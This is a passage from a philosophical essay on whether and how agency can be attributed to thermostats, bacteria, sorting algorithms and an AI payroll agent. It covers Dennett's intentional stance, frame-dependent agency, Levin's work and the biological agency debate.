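People who agree on everything a thermostat does can still disagree about whether it is an agent. Some of their theories may be wrong, or there may be no fact that settles the matter, and "agent" is just a description we adopt when it suits us. In that case, whether machines and organisms share agency would depend more on how we choose to describe them than on the systems themselves.

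### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a system will do. Suppose we want to predict a chess program's next move. From the physical stance, we would calculate how currents flow through the chips, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, we would assume that the program works as its programmers intended, and use what we know of its code. From the intentional stance, we would assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, work out a good move, and expect it to make that move. As Bourrat and Barron (2026) explain in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Dennett thought that talk of goals is usually justified because it succeeds in predicting and explaining what a system does, not because a purpose is hidden inside it.

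The intentional stance isn't always worth taking. Dung notes that describing a pocket calculator as wanting to get its sums right adds nothing, because there is no state that the calculator keeps seeking or restoring. The stance can mislead us about a rolling rock. If the rock wanted to reach the valley, we would expect it to find a way around a wall, but it stops there.

Anyone can treat the rock as an agent, but whether the resulting predictions come true does not depend on that choice. Following Dennett, Dung holds that minimal goals are objective patterns in behaviour and do not exist only relative to an interpreter. Somebody who could calculate every current in the chess program would not need the intentional stance, but the program would still capture undefended queens in thousands of positions, with different currents each time.

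The usefulness of the intentional stance depends on what we want to predict. Dung suggests that we can best predict a large language model by assuming its goal is to predict text accurately. That may help us predict the next word a payroll agent writes. But a manager who wants to predict how the agent will respond to a failed test should assume that it is trying to finish the payroll system. Both descriptions can be accurate, so the stance does not give us a single list of the agent's goals.

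### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we cannot measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. It starts from an account, drawn largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. The paper argues that each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer.

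The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the problem with boundaries using the example of a stick, which may be part of the person using it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change which policy is best for the program.

To identify the source of an action, we have to decide which variables to consider. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, it seems better to attribute the event to the ball and its operator than to say that the wall performs the action of falling. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method for discovering agents depends on the choice of variables, so it may find an agent with one set but not with another.

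Goals are even harder to identify, because any system that produces outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A rock, for example, might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, faces a precise version of this problem. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all ways of behaving earn the same total and are therefore optimal, so this reward is consistent with anything a system could do. To rule it out, we need a further principle, such as a preference for certain kinds of explanation.

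Whether a system adapts also depends on what we count as a change. A fixed rule that assigns an action to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule itself counts.

The argument about goals is the most convincing of these. The argument about boundaries would not persuade Barandiaran and colleagues, who require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. A bacterium meets this requirement much more clearly than a person with a stick does.

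But even a test based on self-maintenance needs a frame. In Bourrat and Barron's test, something is a candidate for having goals if it could maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. A free-living cell passes, but a human gene fails because a cell can copy it only as part of a larger piece of DNA. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Some encode the enzymes they need to do this, so they pass. Others pass only in cells where those enzymes are already present. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of normal environment is somewhat arbitrary.

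The choices that make up a frame can be necessary without being arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues call them both. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger may be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. But physicists know exactly how to convert a velocity from one frame to another, and nobody can yet do the same for agency. Abel and colleagues have not defined their frames mathematically or proved their claim formally. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest Dennett's criterion of usefulness could help.

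### One system in six frames

An invented example shows how much the frame can matter. A company gives its AI agent 100 payroll jobs, and in each one something goes wrong halfway through, such as a file disappearing. We can draw the system's boundary in three places and consider two goals. The table gives the number of successful jobs for each combination.

| What we count as the system | All tests pass | All employees get the right pay |
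|---|---|---|
| The language model alone, answering once | 6 | 4 |
| The model with its tools | 86 | 52 |
| The model, its tools and a payroll clerk who checks the results | 91 | 88 |

Suppose we call a system an agent for a goal if it succeeds in at least 80 jobs. The model alone is then not an agent for either goal. With its tools, it is an agent for passing tests but not for paying people correctly, because some tests repeat mistakes from the old payroll system. If we include the clerk, the larger system is an agent for both goals.

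We chose the boundaries, the goals and the threshold, but not the numbers. Two people who disagree about whether "the AI" is an agent may both be right if one is thinking of the tests and the other of the wages. They disagree about the facts only if they mean the same system, goal and threshold. Some choices suit a purpose better than others. A developer who wants to improve the software should look at the model with its tools, whereas an employee will care only about the pay.

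### Levin's continuum

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin places clocks, thermostats, dogs and people on a single continuum, which he calls the "spectrum of persuadability". To change what a clock does, we have to alter its parts, but we can reset a thermostat's goal, train a dog, and give a person reasons. Levin thinks that when we call something a machine or an agent, we are proposing a set of tools for dealing with it, not describing what it really is. Several sets may suit the same thing, so an orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat your body as a machine even though a psychotherapist would not.

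Some descriptions are still better than others, because experiments can show which tools work. Levin thinks that tools for dealing with goals also work on cells and tissues. *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (Bongard and Levin, 2021) describes how the organs of a tadpole's face rearrange themselves into the face of a frog, even if they start in the wrong places. The tissue reaches the same result from different starting points, which is one mark of goal-directedness.

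Bourrat and Barron find it unclear whether Levin thinks cells and tissues really have goals or that it is just useful to describe them that way. In the essay, Levin denies that any description of a system is uniquely correct, but also says he has staked his laboratory career on cells and tissues having goals. These statements are compatible if "cells have goals" means that methods designed for goal-directed systems work on cells. But then some fact about cells must explain why the methods work on them and not on rocks. The obvious explanation is that cells correct for disturbances and rocks do not.

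Bourrat and Barron would ask separately whether something is a candidate for having goals and whether explaining its behaviour in terms of goals is useful. Tissue is usually a poor candidate, since a skin graft dies unless it gets a blood supply. But describing the arrangement that a tadpole's tissues tend toward may still help to explain how its face develops.

Bongard and Levin also argue that organisms differ from twentieth-century machines but not from machines as such. Some machines now lack the predictability, efficiency and human design that critics of the comparison often attribute to machines. Many learning programs rely on random events. Engineers have produced jet engines and robots with evolutionary algorithms, which generate random designs, score them, and replace the worst with altered copies of the best. The results, like organisms, are often inefficient. Some machines can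 also print and assemble nearly all of their own parts.

Bongard and Levin accept that machines and organisms still differ in some ways. In an organism, cells, tissues and organs each have their own goals while also serving the whole, and sometimes they stop cooperating, as in cancer. Engineers rarely build machines like this, but Bongard and Levin expect that to change.

Their argument is effective against anyone who defines machines as predictable or as products of human design. It is weaker evidence that machines and organisms share agency today, because it partly relies on machines that nobody has built. Future engineers might remove almost any difference we find. Levin largely agrees that life is unlike the machines we have made so far, but doubts that this will be true for long.

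Systems that combine living and engineered parts are a greater problem for people who want a sharp line between agents and non-agents. If organisms are agents and machines are not, they need to say what happens as engineers gradually replace an organism's parts with circuits. Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, avoid the problem by abandoning sharp boundaries between categories. The can-do notion avoids it too, since we can measure how well the combined system controls an outcome without deciding whether it is alive.

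### Numbers that sort themselves

Levin's group has looked for unexpected abilities in some of the simplest programs that computer science students learn. In bubble sort, a central program goes through a list of numbers, compares each pair of neighbours, and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, removed the central program. Each number, which they call a cell, followed its own rule, such as swapping with a neighbour whenever the two were in the wrong order. They also made similar versions of insertion sort and selection sort.

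To imitate damage, Zhang and colleagues "froze" some of the cells. Some frozen cells could not start a swap but could be moved by other cells, while others could not move at all. The self-sorting lists handled this damage better than the ordinary programs. Zhang and colleagues counted an error wherever a cell was smaller than the one before it. With one movable frozen cell, the self-sorting version of bubble sort finished all 100 runs with no errors, and with three it averaged 2.64 errors.

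Zhang and colleagues also report what they call delayed gratification, in which a list moves away from its goal for a while and then makes up the loss. The average score in self-sorting bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. In insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. They conclude that bubble and insertion sort do more backtracking when there are obstacles.

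One can object that the observers have read this ability into the lists through their choice of measure. Zhang and colleagues measure progress by how many cells are larger than the one before. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. Bubble sort swaps the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3. Only one pair is now in the right order, so by this measure the list has moved away from its goal.

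If we instead count every pair in the wrong order, not just neighbours, the swap reduces the count from three to two, so the list has moved closer to its goal. Each swap in bubble sort corrects one pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so by this measure the list never backtracks, with or without frozen cells. The ordinary versions of bubble sort and insertion sort also had higher scores for delayed gratification when there were more frozen cells, so the effect doesn't depend on cells that act for themselves.

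In lists that mixed two rules, cells with the same rule also tended to gather together, although no cell could detect which rule another was following. When Zhang and colleagues mixed bubble and selection cells, the share of cells next to one of their own kind rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72, then fell back as the list became fully sorted. But the peak was already 0.65 in a control experiment where the two groups had different labels and identical rules. The difference was larger for selection and insertion cells, with a peak of 0.69 against 0.57 in the control.

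Zhang and colleagues write that the cells behave as though they had a strong affinity for each other, but also suggest a simpler explanation. Sorting a list takes about 1,100 swaps with selection cells and about 2,450 with bubble cells. The more efficient cells may end up together just because they reach their places sooner, like the fast runners in a race.

In the online post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim draws on a critique by Brett Hall to argue that the study is no longer about sorting programs once each number acts on its own. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns, so it is reasonable to question how new the clustering is, but this does not affect the result with frozen cells. The self-sorting lists became completely sorted despite a damaged cell, which means they had no errors on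 either measure.

Zhang and colleagues describe their cells as having no feedback, because no cell checks whether its moves have worked. But a bubble cell compares itself with its neighbours and stops moving when the order is right, which is a simple kind of feedback. The lists therefore have a modest degree of functional control over their order. The evidence that they also delay gratification or seek company is much weaker.

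### Does agency explain anything in biology?

Biologists have a similar dispute about organisms. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise researchers who claim that all organisms have a capacity for agency that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which is explained by natural selection and the feedback mechanisms it has produced. The other depends on mental representations of goals, which only some animals have. They conclude that this leaves nothing for a general notion of biological agency to explain, and they see no evidence that the notion helps anyone design experiments.

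They also doubt that we can read an organism's goals from its behaviour. Animals tend toward death from many starting points, and most of them stay close to the ground, but it would be pointless to call either a goal. They also do not accept that bacteria must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually. Flight evolved gradually too, but the wingless ancestors of birds could not fly at all.

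Philip Ball replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that agency is something to be explained, and that this argument mistakes it for a rival explanation. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, and melting consists of water molecules breaking their bonds, yet both are real. Ball argues that organisms likewise have agency because of their mechanisms and their evolution. Some proponents have made the stronger claims that DiFrisco and Gawne attack, but others have not.

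Ball's main example is a fox chasing a hare. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares and why hares run away, but not whether this hare will turn left or right. That depends on the terrain, how tired the hare is and how close the fox has come. A theory of agency would explain how animals combine such information and choose between conflicting goals. Ball also compares the fox to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and describes the phage as pursuing its prey. That comparison is unfortunate, because phages cannot swim and just drift until they meet a cell. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium would be a better example.

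Ball is right that explaining where a capacity came from does not show that it is unreal. But DiFrisco and Gawne can reply that neuroscientists already study how animals choose, and biophysicists study how bacteria steer, without a theory of agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), which is sympathetic to biological agency, concedes that no proper theory of it exists yet.

Much of the dispute disappears if agency means functional control. The research on integral feedback in *E. coli* produced a general explanation that also covers machines, and biologists confirmed its predictions. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all of this research, since they too explain goal-directed behaviour by evolved feedback, and Ball could call it a study of agency. DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism has more force against claims like the one in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*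 (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) that there is no life without agency. If being active is enough for agency and all living things are active, it is hard to see what discovery could count against the claim.

The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine that saying organisms really are agents is different from saying they behave as if they were. Biologists often say the second for convenience. They may say that a mother rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it will not survive, when they mean only that natural selection favoured this behaviour. Okasha also suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy name for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always recognised.

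How much Okasha's distinction matters depends on what we mean by agency. A rat could behave as if it knew something without knowing it, but it is much harder to behave as if one controlled an outcome without controlling it. In a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, geometric shapes seem to chase one another around the screen. The shapes only appear to be in control, because the film would run the same way if we held a hand in front of a fleeing triangle. Ball points out that viewers are right to detect agency but wrong about where it is, since it belongs to the people who made the film. If a real object went around the hand, and around every other obstacle we tried, it would actually be able to avoid obstacles.

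### Agency as a profile

There is a middle position between treating agency as a single property and treating it as a mere choice of description. On this view, agency has several dimensions, and there are facts about where a system stands on each of them. Dung sets criteria for each of five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** is minimal if a system keeps returning to certain states. It is high if the system compares possible actions by how likely they are to lead to outcomes it values.
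- **Autonomy** is minimal if the system can start its own behaviour, and high if it also relies mostly on what it has learned.
- **Efficacy** is low if the system acts while a person supervises, and high if it acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring.
- **Planning** requires the system to have learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others. It is higher the further ahead the system can plan.
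- **Intentionality** is the ability to act for reasons, which on Dung's account may involve reflecting on them.

The table applies these criteria to the three running examples.

| Dimension | Thermostat | *E. coli* | AI agent rewriting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | High |
| Autonomy | Minimal, once installed | Minimal | Minimal, since it waits for a task |
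| Efficacy | High, for one quantity | High | Low, while people supervise it |
| Planning | None | None | High |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

Many disagreements about agency are partly about which of these dimensions should count as agency. Davidson's theory of action emphasises intentionality, Dretske's emphasises learning, and Dennett's stance is mainly a way of detecting goal-directedness. The three philosophers can all describe the AI agent accurately and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

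Suppose we combine the ratings into a single score, leaving out intentionality and giving 0 points for "none", 1 for "minimal" or "low", and 2 for "high". The AI agent then scores 6, and the thermostat and the bacterium score 4 each. But if efficacy counts four times as much as each other dimension, the thermostat scores 10 and the AI agent 9. As with the two drones, the ranking depends on the weights. The totals also don't show that the AI agent usually has a supervisor or that the thermostat cannot plan at all.

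Even the full profile leaves out some differences between systems. The bacterium gets the same ratings as the thermostat even though, unlike the thermostat, it maintains itself and didn't get its target from a person. We could add both differences to the table, along with the range of circumstances in which each system succeeds. Choosing the dimensions is therefore part of choosing a frame, but a profile at least shows which dimensions we chose.

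Fourie's typology, published in August 2026, classifies kinds of agency instead of measuring degrees of ability. An agent may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company is a conventional example of a collective, legal, non-human agent, because it can own property and sign contracts. A newborn has legal rights but cannot sign a contract, so it is a legal person without an adult's legal agency. Fourie considers it controversial whether an AI system could be an individual legal agent.

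Legal agency is partly up to us in a way that control is not. A country's legislature could make the payroll agent a legal agent there by giving it the power to sign contracts, but passing a law could not make the agent better at repairing a failed test.
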